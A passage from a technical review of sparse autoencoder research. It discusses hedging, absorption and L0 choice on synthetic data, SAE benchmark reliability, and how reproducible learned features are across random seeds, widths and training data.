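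Crowding explains only part of the pattern. Recovery succeeded in both tests where K ln(M/K) was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. But TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in the most crowded data, while L1 SAEs recovered none in data less than half as crowded.

A weak sparsity penalty may account for much of the L1 failure. With both losses written as half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations, λ worked for Conjecture in 2022 between about 0.0075 and 0.075. Conjecture's features averaged 0.5 when active, so this range was 1.5% to 15% of a typical feature value. The diffuse-phase study used λ = 0.01 for features that averaged 1.5, or about 0.7%, which is less than half the lowest percentage that worked for Conjecture.

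The weak penalty is probably not the only cause. In the same study's runs with half of the feature pairs nested, directions improved as λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.003 but got worse at 0.01. Neither training for twice as long at λ = 0.003 nor switching from full-batch training to the usual small random batches changed the result much. Doubling the width helped more, though the SAEs still recovered under 4% of the features. No run used a penalty as strong, relative to the feature values, as those that worked in 2022, so the two results do not contradict each other.

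## Tests on artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features

Real features are unlikely to be independent. On the word "Canada", a language model might represent "country", "North America" and "starts with C" at once. Features are correlated when the presence of one makes another more or less likely, and a parent feature and its child are an extreme case. Experiments that add these complications one at a time suggest that correlation does little harm when an SAE has enough latents and a suitable L0, but hierarchy can do harm even then.

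### Correlation with too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features, each with value 1 when active. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. Ideally the latent would respond only to feature 1, but it often learned a mixture of the two, which they call feature hedging.

A short calculation shows where the mixture comes from. Suppose the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is. Squared error is lowest if the decoder bias equals the average activation vector on inputs without feature 1, and the bias plus the latent's contribution equals the average on inputs with it. The latent's contribution is therefore the difference between the two averages:

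w_1 + (Pr[2 active | 1 active] − Pr[2 active | 1 inactive]) · w_2

| Relation between the features | Pr[2 given 1] | Pr[2 without 1] | Calculated share of w_2 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 only |
| 2 is a child of 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | a positive share of w_2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | a positive share, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
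| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative share |

In the parent-child case, a pure latent misses feature 2 on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. A mixed latent whose w_2 component is a fifth of its w_1 component adds an error of 0.04 on the 20% of inputs with feature 1 alone, but cuts the error from 1 to 0.64 on the 5% with both features. This lowers the average to 0.04. In the experiment, the w_2 component was slightly larger, about a quarter of the w_1 component, probably because a real latent can also respond more strongly when both features are present.

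A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. A latent with some of w_2 mixed in also responds slightly when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. The penalty doesn't remove the mixing for hierarchical features, because a child feature never occurs without its parent, or for negatively correlated features, because a negative component adds no activity.

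When Chanin and colleagues added a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated features perfectly, even with the weak penalty, so the mixing came from having too few latents. They ran this test only for positive and negative correlations, and the parent-child pair behaves differently.

One test for hedging in language models was to add 64 latents to trained SAEs and continue training both the old and the enlarged versions. If an old latent's decoder direction contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. On Gemma-2-2b, old latents moved along the new latents' directions more than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536, and much more in narrow SAEs. For example, one new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such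 links.

The random directions are a weak comparison, though, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and latents may drift mostly along the high-variance ones whether or not they hedge. The steep decline with width is better evidence, since the toy case predicts it.

### An L0 that is too low

An SAE can also have enough latents but be allowed to use too few of them on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, gave BatchTopK SAEs exactly as many latents as features and varied L0. Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so K was 2. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four.

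With L0 at 2, the SAE learned the true directions. A second SAE started at the true directions but moved away from them when trained with L0 at 1.8. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features. When the correlation was reversed, the component of feature 0 became negative.

The mechanism is much the same as in hedging. BatchTopK drops the weakest activations in a batch, and if it drops a feature's activation, the autoencoder in effect has no latent for that feature on that input. Latents for correlated features can reconstruct part of the missing feature if their directions shift towards its direction.

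Under a strict TopK limit, latents can mix features even when the features are uncorrelated. With two perpendicular features of value 1, two latents, no bias and k = 1, the true dictionary leaves an error of 1 on an input with both features. Turning the latents towards each other by a small angle φ reduces this error to 1 − sin 2φ, a gain of about 2φ. On an input with one feature, the same turn raises the error from 0 to sin² φ, or about φ². For a small enough angle, the gain outweighs the loss however rarely the features occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when L0 is below K, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

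The paper's larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and about 11 features active on an average input. The reported frequencies add up to 9.9, so one of the two figures is slightly off. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for frequent features were the worst.

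The wrong dictionary also reconstructed better. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the lower error at the same L0. When L0 is below K, this comparison would lead them to reject a method that found the true features.

Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

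### Finding the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that researchers can measure without knowing K or the true features. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap. They trained SAEs at a range of L0 values and computed the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0.

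The curve was harder to interpret on real activations. It had a clear minimum for Llama-3.2-1b but was nearly flat over a wide range for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b. In both models it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a labelled concept, also gave its best results at an L0 near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

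Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. One reason for caution is that the toy features were all perpendicular. If related features in a real network overlap, as the directions for the months did in Prieto and colleagues' experiment, the latents in a correct dictionary overlap too, and the lowest average may not occur at the true K. A single L0 may also suit some latents and not others. At L0 = 750 on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer and others more mixed.

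Chanin and colleagues' tests of latents that detect first letters, also on Gemma-2-2b, point to a lower value. The best latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Those SAEs had a different design and the task was narrow, so the results don't refute the figure of 200, but the best L0 evidently depends on what one wants to detect.

### Hierarchy with enough latents

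*A is for Absorption* tests hierarchical features with enough latents to represent each one. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features, four latents, and a very weak L1 penalty. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

They then made feature 1 a child of feature 0 without changing its frequency. This caused absorption. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped responding when feature 1 was active, so its recall fell to 80%. The latent for feature 1 acquired a decoder direction halfway between the two features. The change did not affect the two independent features.

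The researchers looked for absorption in a real model by asking Gemma-2-2b for the first letter of a word. Spelling suits this test because "short" always starts with S, which makes "starts with S" a parent feature and "short" its child. They trained a linear classifier (a probe) for each letter and compared it with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", while a latent for that particular word did.

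Further tests showed that the "short" latent had taken over the general feature. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Zeroing it damaged the model's spelling of the word more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe's direction before zeroing it.

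"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on two other small models. It was more common in wide SAEs and at low L0. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent dominates. But the measure also uses a probe in place of a known true feature, and a probe can learn a category that the network doesn't store as one feature. If the network stores capital S and small s as separate features, a latent that misses half the S words may be correct.

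### Trading one fault for the other

Hedging arises from the reconstruction error and gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, whereas absorption arises from the pressure towards sparsity and gets worse as the SAE gets wider. Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the encoder of the parent's latent, and absorption adds a negative one.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own. If a general latent did not fire on "short", the reconstruction from these first latents would have an error that later latents could not correct. But these first latents form a very narrow SAE, so they hedge.

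Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner level its own weight in the loss. On artificial data with one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 made hedging and absorption nearly cancel. When the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all of them. With a weight of 0.17, the parent's latent still showed hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest. On Gemma-2-2b, an SAE that weighted each level about three quarters as much as the next scored better than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks.

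### A large benchmark with every complication

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench combines overlapping directions, correlation and hierarchy at a larger scale, with M = 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. An average input activates K = 34 features, so K ln(M/K) is 0.27 times the number of dimensions. This ratio was about 0.1 in the successful tests with independent features, so the SynthSAEBench data are more crowded.

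Most of the features are arranged in 128 trees with four levels, which hold 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features in total from top to bottom. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. Each feature above the lowest level has four children, at most one of which can be active. To generate an input, the program draws one random number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. It then switches off every child whose parent is inactive. More general features are active more often, and a child's value rises and falls with its parent's.

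None of the five types of SAE tested came close to recovering the features perfectly. Each had 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million inputs, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best matched cosine similarity, although they reconstructed the inputs poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored about the same as each other. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision.

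For comparison, the researchers trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels for when the feature is active. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. This somewhat overstates the gap between the probes and the SAE, because each probe had a threshold tuned for F1, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. However, the SAE score is also inflated because it averages over latents, each compared with its closest feature, so features with no corresponding latent don't lower it.

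The probes also rule out the encoder's architecture as the reason SAEs detect these features poorly. Each probe computes a dot product and applies a threshold, as an SAE encoder does for one latent. A one-step encoder provably cannot recover every code exactly, but it could detect these features well with weights that SAE training doesn't find.

Matryoshka SAEs may have done well partly because their group sizes matched the data. Their nested groups contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the hierarchy contained 128, 512 and 2,048 features. This match cannot be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs also came first in a variant with two children per feature and deeper trees. However, that variant also had 128 trees, so the size of its top level was unchanged.

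The benchmark also measures recovery of directions separately from recovery of activations. Making feature values more variable improved the directions learned by every type of SAE, because occasional high values make a direction easier to find. But it lowered F1, which measures recovery of activations, because low values are hard to distinguish from interference.

### How Matching Pursuit gains from overlap

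Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both directions and activations. They have no encoder matrix. For each input x, they choose the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with x, subtract x's component along that direction, and repeat on the remainder, for k steps in total.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between features. As the overlap grew, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features' directions and activations less accurately. The other SAEs explained less of the variance.

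The search can use any direction close to the remainder, even if the corresponding feature is inactive. These chance matches explain more of a vector when the space has fewer dimensions. By a rough estimate, 25 directions picked one after another from 4,096 random ones explain about 15% of a random vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 30% in 768 and 60% in 256. Training can improve on random directions, and because it minimizes squared error, it favors directions that cover the space rather than ones that match the features.

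Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why simple encoders are hard to beat. O'Neill and colleagues got better directions from more powerful encoders, but their test was small and used as many latents as features. More powerful encoders may help when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature and make the results worse when it doesn't.

### Width, data or architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE architectures and training, not the linear model of features, which holds exactly in their data. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when the linear model is true, so their failures on language models are weak evidence against it. But those failures may still have a different cause, such as features with several dimensions, and a test that assumes the linear model cannot rule this out.

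"Architecture" here also includes a limit the researchers imposed. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number they needed. The researchers chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well, and their goal is good recovery under these conditions. That goal is reasonable, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the failure a wider SAE would remove.

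Some of it certainly comes from the SAEs' limited width. The 12,288 features outside the 4,096 most frequent have frequencies of at least about 0.0005, so on average six or more of them are active on each input. No dictionary of 4,096 true directions can represent them. This may be why most of the SAEs did better with an L0 of 25 than with the true K of 34.

The hedging calculation gives a rough estimate of how much hedging distorts the latents' directions. If the SAE had latents for exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, about 1,700 of those features would have four children without latents. Suppose one of the four children is active whenever the parent is, each child is equally likely, and all activation values are equal. The parent's latent then gains 0.25 of each child's direction, and its cosine similarity with the true parent direction falls to 0.89.

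If 1,700 latents had a similarity of 0.89 and the rest were perfect, the average would be about 0.95. In a later study of 35 SAEs trained on the same benchmark, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Missing child features can therefore account for only a small part of the shortfall, although the calculation leaves out mixing with other missing features. The wide range at a fixed width also shows that the type of SAE and its L0 strongly affect the scores.

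Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of feature values. Because a child's value follows its parent's, the two keep a nearly fixed ratio, and their sum almost always points in nearly the same direction. With typical benchmark values, representing the pair with a single latent loses only about 0.6% of the pair's squared length. Absorption therefore adds very little reconstruction error, and a low L0 favors it even when more latents are available.

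| Problem | Does it remain at full width? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of correlated features | no, if L0 is high enough | two features with two latents; 50 features with 50 latents |
| Mixing caused by a low L0 | yes | five features with five latents |
| Absorption | yes, with an L1 penalty | four features with four latents |
| Overlapping directions | sometimes | Korznikov and colleagues' tests with 3,200 latents |

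Training SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same data would show how large each effect is on the benchmark. The published variations change the dimensions, correlations, frequencies, values and trees, but not the SAE width.

Peng and colleagues did vary the width of their TopK SAEs, from 128 to 3,072 latents, using data with a simpler hierarchy. The data had 3,072 features in 512 dimensions, arranged in 1,024 families of one parent and two children. Each input contained four families, with the parent and one child active in each, so K was 8. The values of the eight active features varied independently between 0 and 1. Because the data don't determine a child's direction, Peng and colleagues removed the parent's direction before comparing a child with a latent. They counted a family as recovered only if all three members were recovered.

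They also checked whether latents in a narrow SAE had counterparts in every wider one, with a similarity of at least 0.8. With k = 8 and frequencies falling as in their main test with independent features, 91.9% to 99.1% of latents had counterparts with similar activations, depending on the width. For decoder directions, 61.5% of latents had counterparts at a width of 128 and 91.8% at 2,048.

This is roughly what hedging predicts. In a narrow SAE, a parent's latent can be active on the right inputs while its direction leans towards children that have no latents. The lean disappears once the children have their own latents. The agreement suggests that parent-child structure alone need not prevent stable latents. However, the conditions were favourable because they resembled those of Theorem 3, with k equal to K and parent and child values varying separately.

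### Checking the benchmarks themselves

On language models, researchers use substitutes for recovery scores, such as sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether these substitutes track recovery, using artificial versions of three tests from SAEBench, a widely used collection. It applied them to the 35 SAEs mentioned above (five types at seven L0 values) and to an "oracle" that had the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their exact activations.

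Sparse probing trains a classifier on k latents to detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation removes the N latents most important to one probe and checks that related probes still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing N latents corrects the probe. The table gives rank correlations with matched cosine similarity, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse ranking.

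| Test, on features frequent enough to have a latent | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1 and 16) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (k = 1 and 16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (N = 10 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (N = 10 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

At N = 10, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the oracle stores the unwanted concept in a single latent, so removing ten also deletes nine unrelated ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation at N = 10 were unrelated to the quality of the directions and correlated negatively with F1 (−0.69). Chanin advises against using either test.

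Sparse probing did best, which lends some support to its use in choosing L0 for Gemma and Llama. But it did not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the best matched cosine similarity among them was only 0.79.

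## Real networks: whether different autoencoders find the same features

Researchers can't score a language model's SAE against the true features, but they can train a second SAE from different random initial weights and check whether it finds the same latents. Identifiable features should appear in both SAEs if training finds them, so if the latents differ, at least one SAE has missed some of these features.

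Agreement between SAEs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. They minimise the same loss, and where that loss favours absorption, every well-trained SAE should show it. A shared starting point can also produce agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. This shared seed may partly explain why another group found that Gemma Scope latents match well between neighbouring layers.

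### Matching latents

Two SAEs number their latents differently, so the latents must be paired up before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Most later studies kept the 0.7 threshold but changed other details, such as comparing only decoder directions.

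The threshold of 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees, applies to the similarity between two learned latents, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.9 cut-off common on artificial data, which applies to the similarity between a latent and the true direction. Suppose two latents each have similarity c with the true direction, and their errors are perpendicular to each other, as independent errors nearly are in a high-dimensional space. Their similarity with each other is then c², so a pair at 0.7 has c = 0.84. If both latents have the same error, their similarity is 1 whatever c is. The 0.7 threshold is therefore fairly strict when errors are random, but it can't detect an error that both latents share.

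Agreement between runs can also understate how well SAEs recover the true features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The average matched similarity was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs. They attribute the gap to spare latents, which let runs learn different but equally good versions of a feature. The first average also covers 80 pairs and the second 160, so latents that match no feature lower only the second.

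### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as more runs were compared, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline best.

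Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs fell as they added latents or raised k, and rose with longer training. Many of the unmatched latents still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, although the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

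Song and colleagues replied that agreement can be high with suitable training. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average matched similarity of 0.80. This average is not directly comparable with the 42% figure, because two SAEs with 60% perfect matches and the rest at 0.5 would also average 0.80. But in a breakdown of one pair of runs, 83% of the matched latents had a similarity above 0.58, so agreement does seem to have been higher. Their SAEs were half as wide and were trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) instead of a feed-forward layer's output.

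Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE. That is a fair way to show how much agreement is attainable, but choosing an SAE this way is risky because it could favour settings with a strong shared bias.

The largest seed experiment shows how this could happen. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent's decoder direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, using the same cut-off of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several types of SAE.

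| SAE type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

Lowering k made TopK SAEs more stable. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on known features, setting L0 too low turned correct latents into mixtures of features. The k that gives the most reproducible latents may therefore not give the most accurate ones.

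The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with L1 SAEs than with TopK SAEs, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found the most agreement with TopK and BatchTopK. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many latents that were almost never active. Such latents rarely match, so they lower the average agreement over all latents.

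### What the unstable latents are

Stable and unstable latents differ most clearly in how often they activate. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. In GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the written descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

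More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same subspace. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while the features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness results predict this, because features that share a plane violate the spark condition.

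In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The explanation may be right for some of these latents, but the experiment doesn't establish how many.

Another experiment suggests that the loss itself favours some irreproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often across runs, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, but during training some of its latents moved towards directions that reappeared less often.

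SAEs also reach good reconstruction long before their features agree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with small amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of "shared".

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 |
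|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to that of the full-data SAEs. For most latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner even at 5 million tokens (67% for BatchTopK), but this is a much weaker kind of match because the best available partner can still be a poor one. Even the stricter figures may be too high, because the SAEs may have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

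### Changing the width

The usual view has been that latents keep splitting as SAEs grow. Dorrell cites an early example from Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A larger SAE instead had separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text within base64. If splitting continued indefinitely, the features an SAE finds would depend on its width, and no width would be the right one.

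Under the recovery principle, a wider SAE should instead keep the frequent features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to compare texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, doubling the width each time and raising k from 32 to 64 and then to 128 as the SAEs got wider.

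They called a latent persistent if its decoder direction had a match in every wider SAE, at a cut-off of 0.7. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they instead matched latents by activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

For three of the widths, they also trained a second Gemini SAE from a different seed, which shows how much of the loss comes from width.

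| Width | Match in a second run of the same width | Match in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

A latent in an SAE of width 32,768 was almost as likely to reappear in both of the wider SAEs as in another run of the same width, so most of the failures to reappear are probably due to the change of seed. The share of latents that match between seeds falls with width, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the number that match rises, from about 3,600 at width 4,096 to about 17,900 at width 32,768. This is roughly the pattern the recovery principle describes, with a growing core of frequent features and a tail of rarer ones that are recovered less reliably.

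Persistence depends somewhat on k. When Peng and colleagues used 4,096-latent SAEs with k = 128 instead of k = 32, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

Frequent latents account for much of the agreement. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern also limits the result, because the 70% figure describes an SAE that has room only for fairly common features. The experiments don't show how many of the 131,072 latents in the widest SAEs are reproducible, because there was no wider SAE or second run to compare them with.

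The test also supports the general picture more than the theorem behind it, because the theorem guarantees nothing at these widths. Finding no persistent latents would not have contradicted the theorem.

Peng and colleagues' result does not directly conflict with Dorrell's result about unlimited width. They used a fixed k instead of an L1 penalty, and their widest SAE had one latent for roughly every 700 texts. Splitting could still resume at much greater widths.

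### Changing the training data or the model

The recovery principle also predicts overlap between SAEs trained on different texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four subsets of it. They made two subsets by separating the Wikipedia-based datasets from the others, and two more by dividing the same datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions matched, depending on which two SAEs were compared. They also compared principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. Typically about 1% of these matched, and at most 15%.

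Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they can differ even between very similar datasets. When two components have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate both by a large angle. The low score of principal components therefore doesn't show that the datasets were very different. Some comparisons were also between the full collection and one of its subsets, which probably raises the upper end of the SAE range. Even so, 26% is a substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions would essentially never reach 0.7.

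Comparing the two embedding models removes one kind of shared bias. Their vectors lie in different spaces, so their SAEs cannot agree merely because they started from the same directions. Peng and colleagues matched latents by their activations on the same texts. At a width of 131,072, about 11,000 latents (8%) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. However, the two SAEs still shared their training texts and objective.

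### Parents, children and the letter "a"

In their third test, Peng and colleagues checked whether wide SAEs have latents for general and specific concepts at the same time. They used three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of a word, the continent and country of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half of the data and computed its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

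In the geography test, the latents could reliably identify a city's continent only when the text included a question about it, such as "what continent is Lima in". Wider SAEs also have an advantage because they have more latents to choose from, although scoring on separate data removes some of it.

In this test, the category of words beginning with "a" split and then merged again as the Gemini SAEs got wider. F1 for the general category was high at small widths, fell at intermediate widths and rose again at larger ones. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which the chosen "a" latent was active.

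| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by treating the latents of smaller SAEs as "molecules", their term for mixtures of true features. The "a" family goes through the same three stages as the earlier example of pets, cats and dogs. At the middle stage (here, a width of 2,048), the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contain some of the "a" direction, so the general "a" latent is mostly inactive on the words that activate them.

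The same account could explain latents that respond to several loosely related things. One latent in the 4,096-wide SAE was active for the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The widest SAE had separate latents for these.

However, Peng and colleagues measured the mixtures by using the directions in the widest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. This treats those directions as pure by definition, so the measurement can't show whether they are mixtures themselves. The researchers present this part of their work as an illustration.

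The reversal may also depend less on width than it seems. In the main experiment, k rose to 128 at a width of 65,536, so the widest SAEs had more active latents as well as more latents in total. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at the smaller widths too, the general latent did not go missing, and the dip in the "a" category disappeared. They conclude that too small a k may be the main cause of splitting.

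This agrees with the tests on artificial data, where a low L0 produced mixtures even with enough latents. But raising k reduced agreement between seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia and lowered persistence in most of Peng and colleagues' own comparisons, so a value of k that prevents splitting may make the rest of the dictionary less reproducible.

The widest Gemini SAE contained many other apparent hierarchies. Peng and colleagues used activation patterns to extract 114,762 pairs of a broader latent (the parent) and a narrower one (the child), some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Dorrell's result about parents and children does not rule these pairs out, because the SAEs had no L1 penalty and a pair could qualify if the parent was active in as few as about 70% of the cases where the child was active.

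### From stable latents to true features

The letter "a" also shows that a cosine threshold can miss differences between latents. The "a" latent at a width of 2,048 has nearly the same direction as the one at 131,072, with a similarity of about 0.9, so the two count as a match. But the latent at 2,048 is inactive on three quarters of the words beginning with "ab". The "ap" latent at 2,048 would also match its pure counterpart, with a similarity of about 0.84, even though it is partly an "a" latent. Comparing activations does detect the inactivity on "ab" words, which may be one reason persistence was lower by that measure.

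The agreement depends on the network having learned something. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable. This control can't detect errors that arise only when the SAE's objective is applied to a trained network's features. For example, if a network has separate features for dogs and labradors, every SAE may learn the same mixture of the two.

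It is also unclear how far the results on width and training data carry over to chat models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text and is trained to place related texts close together. A layer inside a chat model produces a vector for every token. This vector also has to carry whatever the later layers need to predict the next token, and it may hold more features at once, including short-lived ones with no counterpart in an embedding. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

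## Real networks: estimating the model's parameters and testing against random baselines

Most of the earlier results depend on how fast the feature frequencies p_i fall, how many dimensions d_i each feature fills, and how many features M there are. For a real network, researchers can infer these numbers only from SAEs, whose latents may not match the features.

### How fast frequencies fall

Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they are active, then measured the slope of log frequency against log rank between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They write that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

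The paper defines p_i as proportional to i^−(1+α), so the slope is −(1+α). The measured slopes therefore correspond to α = −0.26 and α = −0.43, which differ from the reported values. The paper appears to have treated the slope as −α.

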